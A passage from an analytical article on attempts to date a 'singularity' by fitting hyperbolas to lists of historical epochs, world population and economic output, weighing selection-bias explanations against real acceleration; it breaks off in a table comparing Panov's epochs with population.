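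Without the right equation, the estimated singularity date can change with the period fitted, as Yakovenko's refits show. He fitted world population separately for two periods, using a curve that starts out exponential and becomes hyperbolic as the singularity approaches. The best singularity date was 3130 for the data from 10,000 BC to 1700, but 2030 for the data from 1700 to 2000, which is close to von Foerster's date.

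The dates differ so much because population growth departed from its earlier pattern. According to Yakovenko, its speed roughly quadrupled around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Even with exact population figures for every earlier century, Elizabeth I could have missed this change, because its cause did not yet exist. If he is right, a single hyperbola fits the whole period well partly because it combines two different kinds of growth.

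Recent data can also move the date. Bellina and colleagues fitted a curve to population from 1000 to 2020, forcing it to match the 2020 population, and got 2084. That is 57 years later than the 1960 result, partly because the data now include decades of slower growth.

### What an honest error range would include

Published margins of error can be much too narrow. Korotayev's estimate of 2027 from the Panov list falls outside the ranges that Panov (2004 ± 15) and Bellina and colleagues (2016 ± 3) calculated from the same epochs.

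The scatter of the intervals around the curve is the easiest part of the uncertainty to calculate. A standard method is to accept every t* whose squared error is not significantly larger than the minimum. At the 95 per cent level, this gives a range of about 2000 to 2075 on both lists. The calculation assumes that the errors in different intervals are independent, which is not quite true, since a misdated epoch lengthens one interval and shortens the next.

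Dating errors add little uncertainty to the estimate. Modis averaged clusters of events, so his last epoch could easily be five years off. The regression date is 2029 if that epoch is placed at 1995, about 2024 if it is placed at 1990, and about 2035 if it is placed at 2000.

The choice of epochs matters more. Leaving out, merging, splitting or adding recent epochs on the Modis list gave dates from 2005 to 2085. These changes also affect the scatter, so the two ranges partly overlap and a researcher shouldn't simply add them. It would be better to draw many plausible lists, vary the dates within their known ranges, fit each list by more than one method and report the full spread of results. It would also help to end each list at several epochs, since the fits in the table that end between 1775 and 1995 give dates from 2006 to about 2130.

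Some uncertainty would remain even if a researcher knew the law exactly, because the next epochs might come early or late by chance. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which improvements to AI software arrive at random and each one shortens the expected wait for the next by the same factor. They proved that the uncertainty about the time left is always the same proportion of that time, so it shrinks in years as the singularity approaches.

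In their model, the standard deviation of the time left, divided by its average, is

√((1 − q)/(1 + q)),

where q is the next expected wait divided by the current one. For epochs, q would be one divided by the shortening factor α. The Modis list's average factor of 2.12 gives 60 per cent, and Panov's 2.67 gives 67 per cent. If 34 years were left in 1995, the uncertainty would be about 20 years even with a perfectly known curve. This is probably too much for the epoch lists, whose intervals are far more regular than the random waits in the model, and Li and colleagues say that their result does not cover other kinds of model. But a margin that grows with the distance to the date also fits the figures for Charlemagne and Napoleon.

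The range should also be lopsided, which a single "plus or minus" figure can't show, because the singularity can't come before the last epoch on the list but can come much later. When two intervals are almost equal, as the last two on the Modis list are, a small change can move the three-epoch date by centuries or remove it altogether. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in their model. If a forecaster is unsure whether growth is only just fast enough to produce a singularity, very late dates remain so likely that the average waiting time is infinite, even assuming the singularity will eventually come.

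Together, these sources of error suggest a range from about 2000 to well into the twenty-second century, and even that range assumes that the same curve continues to hold. A margin of error calculated from population data up to 1700 would not have allowed for the effect of fossil fuels, and one calculated from an epoch list can't allow for a comparable change in the future. Forecasters should therefore give a separate estimate of how likely the curve is to fail before t*, and explain where that estimate comes from, since the list can't supply it.

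## Whether the pattern comes from how people write history

All the dates so far are based on the assumption that the intervals between epochs really shrank. But people know and care more about recent events and divide recent history more finely, so the intervals in a list written in any century might shrink towards the time of writing. The fitted curve would then describe the habits of the people who compile lists, and its end date would carry no information about the future.

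### Even spacing on a powers-of-ten timeline

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a 2006 post on the blog Deep Freeze 9, gives a short derivation to support this suspicion. It starts with a compiler who wants to cover a very long period and include recent events, so that the list means something to readers. The compiler therefore uses a logarithmic timeline, marked in powers of ten, and spreads events fairly evenly along it.

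This alone produces the acceleration:

1. Let a be the number of years from an epoch to the present, and b the number of years from the next epoch to the present. Even spacing means that log a − log b is the same for every pair of neighbours.
2. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a/b is also the same for every pair. Call this ratio α.
3. The interval between the two epochs is a − b, which equals a(1 − 1/α).
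4. Since α never changes, every interval is the same fraction of the time between its first epoch and the present.

For example, suppose someone in the year 2000 places two epochs in each power of ten, starting 10,000 years ago.

| Years before 2000 | Approximate date | Years to the next epoch | Interval as a share of the years before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8000 BC | 6,838 | 68% |
| 3,162 | 1160 BC | 2,162 | 68% |
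| 1,000 | AD 1000 | 684 | 68% |
| 316 | 1684 | 216 | 68% |
| 100 | 1900 | 68 | 68% |
| 32 | 1968 | 22 | 68% |
| 10 | 1990 | – | – |

The epoch rate is 1.46/(2000 − t), a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1 and an R² of 1. The calculation doesn't depend on what happened on any of these dates. This explanation therefore predicts the exponents close to 1 that impressed Korotayev.

The blogger checked the argument by plotting Modis's data on ordinary axes, with the time to the next event against the time before the present. A straight line fit the data with an R² of 0.7, which the blogger considered surprisingly good for such rough data. The fit only weakly supports the argument, because the few epochs more than a billion years old largely determine the line, and because a real hyperbola would also give a straight line, since its intervals are proportional to the time left before the singularity.

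The blogger also suggested why compilers space events this way. Someone living in 1600 would have listed as many world-changing events for the previous century as we would for the twentieth. A modern compiler reduces that earlier century to "the Reformation" but lists flight, radio, nuclear weapons and the internet separately. This tendency to think recent events more significant than distant ones is called the "Special Present fallacy". The blogger didn't think it explained everything, and suspected that population growth was still the main cause of the acceleration in recorded history.

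Some of Modis's material fits this account. Sagan's evenly divided calendar shows no acceleration over the last five thousand years, but Modis sorted his dates into spans that widen with age, much like a logarithmic timeline. Panov didn't use such spans, but he took several early epochs from geologists, whose eras also get shorter. The Palaeozoic lasted about 290 million years and the Mesozoic about 185 million, and the Cenozoic has lasted 66 million so far. Part of this shortening may be real, but younger rocks are also better preserved, which makes finer divisions possible.

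### A date at the compiler's own present

If the events on a list are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the intervals between them shrink to zero in the year from which the compiler counts back. Panov's singularity date of 2004, which he calculated in 2003, fits this prediction almost perfectly. Korotayev's date of 2029, calculated from the Modis list, seems to contradict it, because Modis counted back from 2000.

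But the Modis list fits a date of 2000 almost as well as 2029. Changing the date from 2029 to 2000 in Korotayev's regression raises the squared error by about a fifth and lowers R² from 0.9989 to 0.9987. (Refits in this section without a named author are illustrations.) Each of the first 25 intervals takes up between 34 and 75 per cent of the time remaining until 2000 when it begins. The last interval, from 1950 to 1995, takes up 90 per cent.

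If the epochs were evenly spaced, one would fall in about 1977, but Modis lists none there. Adding one for the first mass-market personal computers, which went on sale that year, moves the regression date from 2029 to about 2010. Most of the time between the list's compilation and the estimated singularity therefore comes from one gap near the end of the list.

Compilers have a good reason to leave such gaps, because the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. Schmidhuber (2006) makes this point about his own field in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*. If a compiler hesitates to include events from the last few decades, the final interval will be too long for even spacing, and the fitted date will fall some decades after the time of writing.

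Other dates fit the prediction less well. Grinchenko's date, 1981, was 25 years in the past when he published it, and the list of economic crises, from a 1996 study, gave 2080. Panov's epochs are also not simply evenly spaced back from 2003, although the date for his whole list is consistent with that. Even spacing would give the same date for the human epochs alone, but Korotayev showed in his slides that Panov's formula gives a much later one.

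### The empty half of the graph

Kurzweil's graphs plot the time from each event to the next against the time from that event to the present, with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the next event has already happened, the first time can't be longer than the second. For example, an event 1,000 years ago can't have an interval of 2,000 years after it. No point can lie above the diagonal where the two times are equal, whatever happened in history.

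The opposite corner, where old epochs that quickly followed one another would appear, is nearly empty for another reason. If two turning points happened 200 million years ago and only a decade apart, nobody could date them precisely enough to tell them apart, and a compiler would merge them anyway. The points can therefore lie only in a band below the diagonal, and this band is narrow compared with the eight or nine powers of ten the graph covers. Any set of points scattered along such a band looks like a straight line.

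This limit does not produce the acceleration by itself. If an epoch occurred every 100 years for 10,000 years, the points would form a horizontal line at 100 years, entirely within the permitted half of the graph. A list of evenly spaced epochs would therefore look quite different from Kurzweil's.

A short list of evenly spaced epochs could not include both the Milky Way and the transistor. If Modis's 26 intervals were equal, each would last about 385 million years, and the list would have nothing between the dinosaurs and the present. A list with one epoch every 50 years since the origin of life would have 80 million entries. The intervals must shrink enormously in any list that covers billions of years in a few dozen entries and includes the twentieth century, which leaves open only how regularly they shrink.

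Intervals don't have to be very regular to give a high R². Picking 27 dates at random along a logarithmic timeline from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago would typically give an R² of about 0.97. The Modis list has an R² of 0.9989, so its intervals are much more regular than random ones. They differ from the curve by about a fifth, whereas intervals between random dates would typically differ from it by a factor of two or three.

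This extra regularity does not clearly favour real acceleration. If epochs arrived by chance at a hyperbolically rising rate, they would scatter just as widely as the random dates. Intervals as even as Modis's would require either that each epoch needs a fairly fixed build-up before the next can begin, or that the compiler avoids crowding and fills gaps. Modis merged neighbouring events into clusters, so the second explanation needs no new assumption.

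### Schmidhuber's list of lifetimes

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber states the spacing of his epochs explicitly. Each epoch is half as far from 2040, which he calls Omega, as the one before. He measures these distances in lifetimes of 80 years. The table shortens his descriptions and adds calendar dates calculated from his rule.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | What he places there |
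|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Sumer and Egypt, writing |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, gunpowder, Renaissance, Reformation |
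| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Still to come when he wrote |

*2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* contains a later version of the list that extends into the future. It predicts that by about 2020 many computers will have substantially more raw power than a human brain. For about 2030, it includes the question of whether self-improving programs will start a runaway evolution of "superminds".

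He allows each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent", but some of his entries fall well outside that range. Ten percent of eight lifetimes is 64 years, so the events he assigns to 1400 should fall between 1336 and 1464. The Mongol Empire was at its largest in about 1279, and the Reformation began in 1517, so both miss 1400 by nearly twice the allowed error.

Such allowances make the pattern easy to find. Margins of 10 per cent around dates spaced by repeated halving cover 29 per cent of a logarithmic timeline. Margins of 19 per cent, which are needed to include the Mongols and the Reformation, cover more than half. Almost any major event would then have an even chance of falling close enough to one of the predetermined dates, and a historian with several events to choose from in each period would nearly always find one that fits.

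Schmidhuber doubts the list. He discloses that he was born in 1963, would like to witness Omega, and can't expect to live long past 2040. This might lead him to find patterns that suit his wishes and ignore others. He adds that the historians Kurzweil cites are all contemporary and presumably share a similar bias.

He also proposes that both individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that get longer the further back they lie. For example, the events of two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as those of four to eight lifetimes ago. If only one or two important memories survive from each stretch, the remembered events will seem to come faster towards the present. He thinks this may be why there have always been prophets who thought the end was near. Schmidhuber (2012), an update of the paper, still asks whether the convergence of history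 is only a by-product of memory.

This is the Deep Freeze 9 argument in powers of two instead of ten, except that it doesn't depend on anyone drawing a timeline. If historians already allocate space in their books this way, even someone who copies dates from those books without any plan will get a list with shrinking intervals. That would also explain why people in different countries produce similar lists.

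He mentions another possible rule, under which the memory devoted to everything older than n years shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That rule would not produce these epoch lists, because each doubling of age would contain half as many epochs as the one before, leaving the distant past almost empty.

Even the equal-memory rule doesn't quite explain the date of 2040. People look back from the present, which was 2006 for Schmidhuber. The epochs of 1880, 1960 and 2000 were then 126, 46 and 6 years old, so their ages fall by factors of 2.7 and 7.7 instead of 2. Under the rule, there would be at least one more epoch between 1960 and 2000, where the Modis list also has a gap.

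### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil on extending the line

In 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart stopped about thirty years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. This is roughly right, because if the gap after each invention is about half the time from that invention to the present, an invention made a month ago should be followed by another within two weeks. Drum, who otherwise agreed with Kurzweil about AI, wondered why the singularity wasn't already imminent.

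Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot. A time axis that counts back from the present in powers of ten can't extend into the future, because it never reaches zero. He considered extending a straight line valid only if the time axis was linear and the other axis logarithmic, and only after checking that the trend would not hit physical limits. He also said that exponential trends never reach a mathematical singularity, though they reach "fantastic levels eventually".

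Kevin Kelly took Drum's point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He called the singularity a "traveling mirage", arguing that any such graph puts it at time zero, which is always the present. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and a chart drawn in 3006 would put it in 3006.

Kelly's Franklin example can be tested with Modis's epochs up to 1775. Counted back from 1800, they form a nearly straight line, with an R² of about 0.998, so the graph would have looked just as convincing then. But a regression that searches for the best date would have given about 2130, because the last intervals before 1775 are too long for a singularity in 1800. Kelly is therefore right about the graph, but a regression can detect a mismatch with the assumed date that isn't visible on the graph, at least for a list chosen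 with hindsight.

Kelly weakened his case by treating the curve as exponential. An exponential has no special year, because however far someone extends it, the newest part looks steep and the older parts look flat. A hyperbola does have one, the year when it goes to infinity, but a graph that counts back from the present can't show which year that is.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" for the reasons Kelly had given. He said the charts were meant to show only that biological and technological evolution had accelerated. He also said infinity was irrelevant because by "singularity" he meant something like the edge of a black hole, past which it is hard to see.

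This answers Drum's objection, but it doesn't make the chart good evidence of acceleration. Kurzweil gives up the date and keeps the claim of acceleration, yet evenly spaced choices would make the chart show acceleration whether or not any had occurred. His better evidence is another graph, which shows how many years the telephone, television, mobile phones and other inventions took to reach mass use. It uses the same measure for every invention, which leaves the compiler less freedom, although someone still has to choose the inventions and the graph covers only modern times.

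Korotayev's regression does not count back from the present, so Kurzweil's rule about log-log plots does not apply to it. But it uses the same epochs, so it is just as exposed to bias in how people chose them.

### The Weber–Fechner law

The Weber–Fechner law in psychology describes a bias that could produce the pattern. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that people notice a difference between two weights only if it is large enough in proportion to the weights. Gustav Fechner concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If the law applies to how people perceive the past, the step from 10 to 20 years ago would feel as large as the step from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. The computer scientist Kreinovich reports that, in experiments, subjective time grows roughly with the logarithm of physical time.

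The law can't apply directly to most of an epoch list, because compilers didn't live through periods like the Jurassic but read about them in books. To explain the whole list, the bias would have to affect either the people who write those books or compilers' sense of how large a gap looks on the page. Both are plausible, but experiments on people's sense of time don't establish either.

Korotayev wrote a chapter on this objection, *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (Korotayev, 2020). He concedes that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but concludes that real hyperbolic acceleration is the main explanation for the Modis and Panov lists. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book that contains the chapter, Harper (2020) says Korotayev "clearly shows" the pattern to be real, but doesn't describe the proof.

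Other contributors to the same book disagree about the shape of the curve. Harper reports that Snooks finds an exponential trend and Widdowson finds a chain of S-shaped curves inside a larger one. Neither shape has a mathematical singularity. In *The Singularity in Big History*, their summary of the book, Korotayev and LePoire acknowledge that human perception casts doubt on the trends. They add that the trend seems to help people understand long time scales, but a trend that came entirely from bias could help in the same way.

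Korotayev's main independent evidence is world population, because population figures are not compiled by choosing turning points. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2020), he reports a correlation of 0.997 between the epoch rate and world population for the human part of history, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For a separate list of technological phases, which he compiled with Grinin and others, the correlation with population is 0.992.

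Any two series that rise slowly for millennia and then very steeply will correlate strongly, so a correlation of 0.997 can't show that the compilers' epochs track real change. For example, suppose a list has epochs 10,240 years before 2000, then 5,120, then 2,560, and keeps halving until 40 years before 2000. This list contains no historical information, yet its epoch rates have a correlation of about 0.99 with rough estimates of world population.

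The population record may not be a perfect hyperbola either. Valentin Kononov, in *Мистика и истина гиперболического закона* ("The mystique and truth of the hyperbolic law"), finds that the classic results depend almost entirely on estimates for 1650 to 1970, and that population followed other patterns in other periods. Even so, people became far more numerous and invented far more in the last few centuries than in any earlier period of the same length. That supports acceleration in general, but not Modis's or Panov's particular intervals, and it can't support the part of their lists before humans existed.

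The agreement between Modis and Panov doesn't settle the question either. They worked within a few years of each other, so if everyone has the bias, it would push their dates towards the same years even if they worked independently.

### Tests that could separate the two explanations

Lists from earlier centuries would be the most direct test. If the pattern comes from how writers select events, the intervals in an old list should shorten towards its author's lifetime. If the acceleration is real, a list from 1500 should have long intervals near its end and point to a date well after 1500.

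In at least one famous early scheme, the ages don't get steadily shorter toward the present. The English monk Bede, writing in 725, divided the past into ages of 1,656, 292, 942, 473 and 589 years, followed by a sixth that had already lasted more than seven centuries. So people don't always compress the past logarithmically. But Bede took his boundaries from the Bible, including the Flood, King David and the Babylonian captivity, and wasn't trying to rank events by importance. A fair test would need many chronicles and school histories whose authors freely chose their own boundaries.

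Another approach is to choose events by a fixed rule that ignores how long ago they happened. For example, a rule could include every extinction known to have killed about three quarters or more of all species. That gives the five usual mass extinctions, about 445, 372, 252, 201 and 66 million years ago. The intervals between them are 73, 120, 51 and 135 million years, which show no acceleration. This doesn't refute Panov, because extinctions don't measure complexity. However, two of his epochs, the beginnings of the Mesozoic and the Cenozoic, coincide with extinctions on this list, and the spacing of his biological epochs depends on which other events he put around them.

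For human history, researchers could select events by a rule, such as every doubling of energy use per person or of the size of the largest city. They would need to choose the measure before looking at the dates, and allow for how much evidence has been lost from each period. They could also ask historians to compile lists as if writing in 1800 or 1900, using only sources from that time, and check whether the fitted singularity date shifts with the assumed year of writing.

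The same compiler could also repeat the exercise decades later. The estimated date should stay roughly the same if history is really accelerating towards it, but move later by about one year per year if the pattern comes only from selection. Adding Modis's 2023 epoch for artificial intelligence to his old list, which counted back from 2000, delays the regression date by nearly twenty years. This is closer to the shift expected from selection, but it rests on only one new epoch, and the original date was already uncertain by decades.

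## Comparing epochs with population and economic output

Population and economic output provide a check on the epoch lists because measuring them does not require choosing which historical events matter. If both accelerate like the epochs and extrapolate to the same date, the pattern in the lists is less likely to come from selection alone. However, the check covers only the human epochs, and most early figures are rough estimates because few countries held a census before the nineteenth century.

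### The equation of 1960

Von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, wrote the 1960 study of world population with his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. *Science* published it in November of that year under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted this curve to their 24 estimates:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people alive in year t. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that under the equation the doubling time would have fallen to five years in 2016 and to six months in late 2025.

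The equation departs from the usual assumption that a population grows exponentially until it runs short of food. Hart (2026) explains in *News just in* that this assumption describes bacteria in a dish, but people can think. Von Foerster and his students argued that people cooperate to solve the problems that limit other species, so a larger population might grow faster. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

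The choice of the exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so it could only place the date between 2021 and 2032.

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules was hopeless, and to persuade people to limit population growth before natural limits did. Von Foerster expected some social, biological or ecological control to emerge, which the paper called a "people-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. Rocha was responding to Javier Birchenall's retrospective in *Science*,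 *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), which covers the equation's early successes and later failure. Rocha welcomes the attention to the model but thinks Birchenall missed the humour.

### When population left the curve

Solving the equation for each billion gives the year in which it expected the population to reach that size.

| World population | Year from the 1960 equation | Actual year |
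|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1964 | 1960 |
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 |
| 5 billion | 1989 | 1987 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 |

For the first thirty years, the equation's population forecasts were too low, but they were still more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), a bdnews24.com summary of an article in *The Independent*. The equation appeared in textbooks and in a US Supreme Court case on abortion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

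Korotayev dates the break about twenty years earlier, to the early 1970s. Both dates are reasonable, because the growth rate and the size of the population fell below the equation's values at different times. The growth rate did so in the mid-1970s, but the population was then well above the curve and stayed above it for almost two decades. Korotayev also used a slightly higher curve, 215 billion/(2027 − t), and the population began to fall below that one in the 1970s.

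The annual percentage growth rate shows the break more directly. On a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, it equals one divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so any year's growth rate implies a date. By Johansen and Sornette's figures, growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1970, which implied 48 more years and a singularity in about 2018. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the population at about 8.3 billion in 2026, growing by about 0.85 per cent, or 70 million people, a year. That implies another 118 years and a singularity in about 2144, 126 years later than the 1970 rate implied.

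The equation failed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. The 1960 paper had urged the world to halve its birth rate, and the global rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. But no one could have predicted from the 24 estimates when the birth rate would fall.

### Other dates from population and output

Total output grows faster than population when output per person is also rising. If population and output per person both rise in proportion to 1/(t* − t), where t* is the singularity date, their product rises in proportion to 1/(t* − t)². In *Introduction to Social Macrodynamics* (2006), Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina fitted this squared hyperbola to estimates of world output from AD 1 to 1973 and got a singularity date in the middle of 2005. The political scientist Rein Taagepera had also put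 the date for output near 2005. The fitted curve becomes infinite at its singularity date, but world output grew by 4 to 5 per cent in 2005.

The estimated date depends heavily on whether one fits a simple or a squared hyperbola. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) fits a simple hyperbola to both population and output, using figures by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Nielsen plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at t*. The fits put t* at about 2044 for population and 1979 for output. Fitting the squared form to similar output data gives a date 26 years later than Nielsen's output date.

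Nielsen says population and economic output both departed from their curves around 1950. For population, that date is hard to reconcile with his own fit, since the actual population stayed above his curve until about 2012.

Johansen and Sornette's log-periodic curve gave the same date, 2052 ± 10, for both population and output. A plain power law fitted to the same population data gave 2078, with an exponent of 1.9 instead of 0.99. For output, they fitted the curve to the logarithm, which grows far more slowly than output itself, so their date is not comparable with 2005. They interpret the slowdown since 1970 as the rounding-off expected near a singularity in any finite system. The slowdown began about 80 years before their date, which is only 4 per cent of the two thousand years in their data.

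Bellina and colleagues refitted the population data and got a singularity date of 2084. They also fitted a squared hyperbola to economic output, making it pass through the last observation, and got 2048. To test the population curve, they used it to predict one year's increase and got about 120 million people. The actual increase averaged 75 million a year between 2020 and 2023. They say the two figures align, although the prediction is 60 per cent too high.

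Their output date has more serious problems:

- They calculated that 27.7 years were left at the last observation, in 2018, but added them to 2020. The date should be about 2046.
- On a squared hyperbola, yearly growth is two divided by the years left, so their curve implies growth of 7.2 per cent in 2018. They left out the factor of two, got 3.6 per cent, and reported a good match with the actual 3 per cent.
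- Their figure for world output in 2018 is 3.4 million billion dollars, more than 25 times the size of the world economy. Divided among the 169 countries in the data, it comes to about 20,000 billion dollars each, roughly the size of the United States economy. An output of $20,000 per person would be typical, so they may have added up output per person by mistake and labelled the total in billions.

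David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, treated growth as partly random in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, but chance also pushes output up or down at every moment, so the model gives a spread of dates instead of one. Fitted to output from 10,000 BC to 2019, it gave a median date of 2047, with individual simulated paths spread over decades. Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each observation from earlier ones. Growth was faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and slower than predicted in recent decades. Such long runs of errors in the same direction suggest that something other than independent chance events affected growth.

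| Series | Source | Curve | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Von Foerster and his students | Hyperbola, exponent 0.99 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| Population | Nielsen | Simple hyperbola | about 2044 |
| Population | Johansen and Sornette | Power law, exponent 1.9 | 2078 |
| Population | Bellina and colleagues | Simple hyperbola pinned to 2020 | 2084 |
| Population and output | Johansen and Sornette | Log-periodic | 2052 ± 10 |
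| Output | Nielsen | Simple hyperbola | 1979 |
| Output | Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina | Squared hyperbola | 2005 |
| Output | Roodman | Hyperbolic growth with random shocks | median 2047 |
| Output | Bellina and colleagues | Squared hyperbola pinned to 2018 | 2048 as published, about 2046 corrected |

These dates span more than a century, even though the fits don't involve choosing epochs. The match between von Foerster's 2027 and the dates from the two epoch lists therefore depends on using the 1960 fit. Every other row gives a date at least 15 years away from the lists' dates.

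### One curve or several phases of growth

The economist Robin Hanson offered an alternative interpretation in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He found that a few exponential phases, each much faster than the last, also fit two million years of estimated output. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry became dominant.

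Within each phase, growth is steady, so this account has no t*. Farming and industry are its only turning points after the first humans, and most of the epochs on the Modis and Panov lists made no lasting difference to the growth rate. Hanson did expect another jump, because each earlier phase had multiplied output a few hundred times before the next began. He thought this weakly suggested a new phase within a century. If the next jump is as large as the last two, the economy would double every few weeks. That would be a technological singularity by most definitions, but two earlier jumps are little evidence of when a third would happen.

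The farming era helps to distinguish the two accounts, because a hyperbola requires growth to speed up throughout it. With t* at 2027, population growth should have averaged 0.025 per cent a year from 5000 BC to AD 1 and 0.09 per cent from AD 1 to 1500. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which Korotayev uses for the second millennium, puts world population at about 5 million in 5000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. These figures give average growth of 0.07 per cent a year for the first period and 0.06 per cent for the second, and this lack of acceleration favours Hanson's account.

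The atlas's early figures could easily be wrong by a large factor, though. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel judged the figures for ancient and medieval times too unreliable to show whether growth had been speeding up. He thought a single large change around the Industrial Revolution could explain most of the apparent trend. Nielsen, by contrast, argues that a straight line on his graph rules out a separate industrial take-off.

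Estimates of early economic output are even less reliable. The economist Bradford DeLong, whose series Johansen and Sornette used, had almost no direct evidence of incomes in the distant past and estimated them largely from population growth. His output series therefore depends mainly on population figures for most of history, so finding the same singularity date in both series does not independently confirm it.

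### More people, more inventors

The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation for hyperbolic population growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It builds on Thomas Malthus's argument that a population grows until it has used up any gain in food production. Kremer added that each person has some chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people should produce twice as many inventions.

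In a simple version of the model, A is the level of technology, L is the population, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a fixed supply of land limits production.

1. Output is A × L^(1 − θ), so output per person is A/L^θ. More people on the same land produce less each.
2. Under Malthus's assumption, the population adjusts until output per person is back at subsistence. L^θ therefore rises in proportion to A, and the percentage growth of the population is 1/θ times that of technology.
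3. Since everyone is a potential inventor, the percentage growth of technology is gL, where g is a constant.
4. Combining the last two steps gives (dL/dt)/L = (g/θ)L, or dL/dt = (g/θ)L².

The yearly increase is proportional to the square of the population, which is the rule for a hyperbola.

Kremer's most persuasive evidence compares regions that were cut off from one another, so it does not depend on ancient population totals. When the ice sheets melted more than ten thousand years ago, rising seas separated the peoples of the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, off Tasmania. If more people produce more inventions, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out.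 This order matches the model's prediction, though five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

The model also allows for an end to hyperbolic growth. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, output per person rises above subsistence. If richer parents then have fewer children, step 2 no longer holds, and population stops following the hyperbola.

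### Fomin's link between population and epochs

Korotayev's colleague Alexey Fomin used the population hyperbola to explain why epochs should accelerate. He found that, in the human part of Panov's list, the population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one epoch and the next. That is close to Panov's shortening factor of 2.67. Fomin then showed that the two factors have to be equal if population grows hyperbolically and multiplies by the same factor α between epochs:

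1. Let the population be K/x, where x is the number of years left until t* and K is a constant.
2. If the population has multiplied by α by the next epoch, the years left must have fallen to x/α.
3. The time left therefore shrinks by the same factor at every epoch, as in Panov's progression, so the intervals also shorten by a factor of α and the epoch rate is [α/(α − 1)]/x.
4. Dividing the epoch rate by the population, K/x, leaves α/[(α − 1)K]. The years left have cancelled out, so the ratio never changes.

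The epoch rate is therefore proportional to the population. Kremer's mechanism can explain this. If twice as many people have twice as many ideas, breakthroughs should come twice as often.

Bellina and colleagues object that Korotayev was wrong to equate the two hyperbolas, because the one for epochs describes a rate and the one for population describes a total. In their theory, new epochs come from combinations of any number of earlier elements, while population growth comes only from pairs. The distinction between rate and total is correct, and Korotayev makes it himself in an appendix. But it does not count against Fomin, whose argument connects the rate of new epochs to the total population. Pairs also explain population growth poorly. Doubling a city's population quadruples the number of possible couples, but each person still has about the same number of children.

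A better test is whether the population multiplied by a steady factor from one epoch to the next. The next table uses Panov's dates with rough population figures from McEvedy and Jones and, after 1950, the United Nations. The last column gives the total person-years lived during each interval. On Korotayev's population curve with α at 2.67, this total should always be about 210 billion.

| Interval on Panov's list | Population at start and end (millions) | Multiplied by | Person-years (billions) |
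|---|---|---|---|
| Farming to first cities | 4 to 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| First cities to Iron Age empires | 10 to 80 | 8 | 90 |
| Iron Age empires to Middle Ages | 80 to 190 | 2.4 | 180 |
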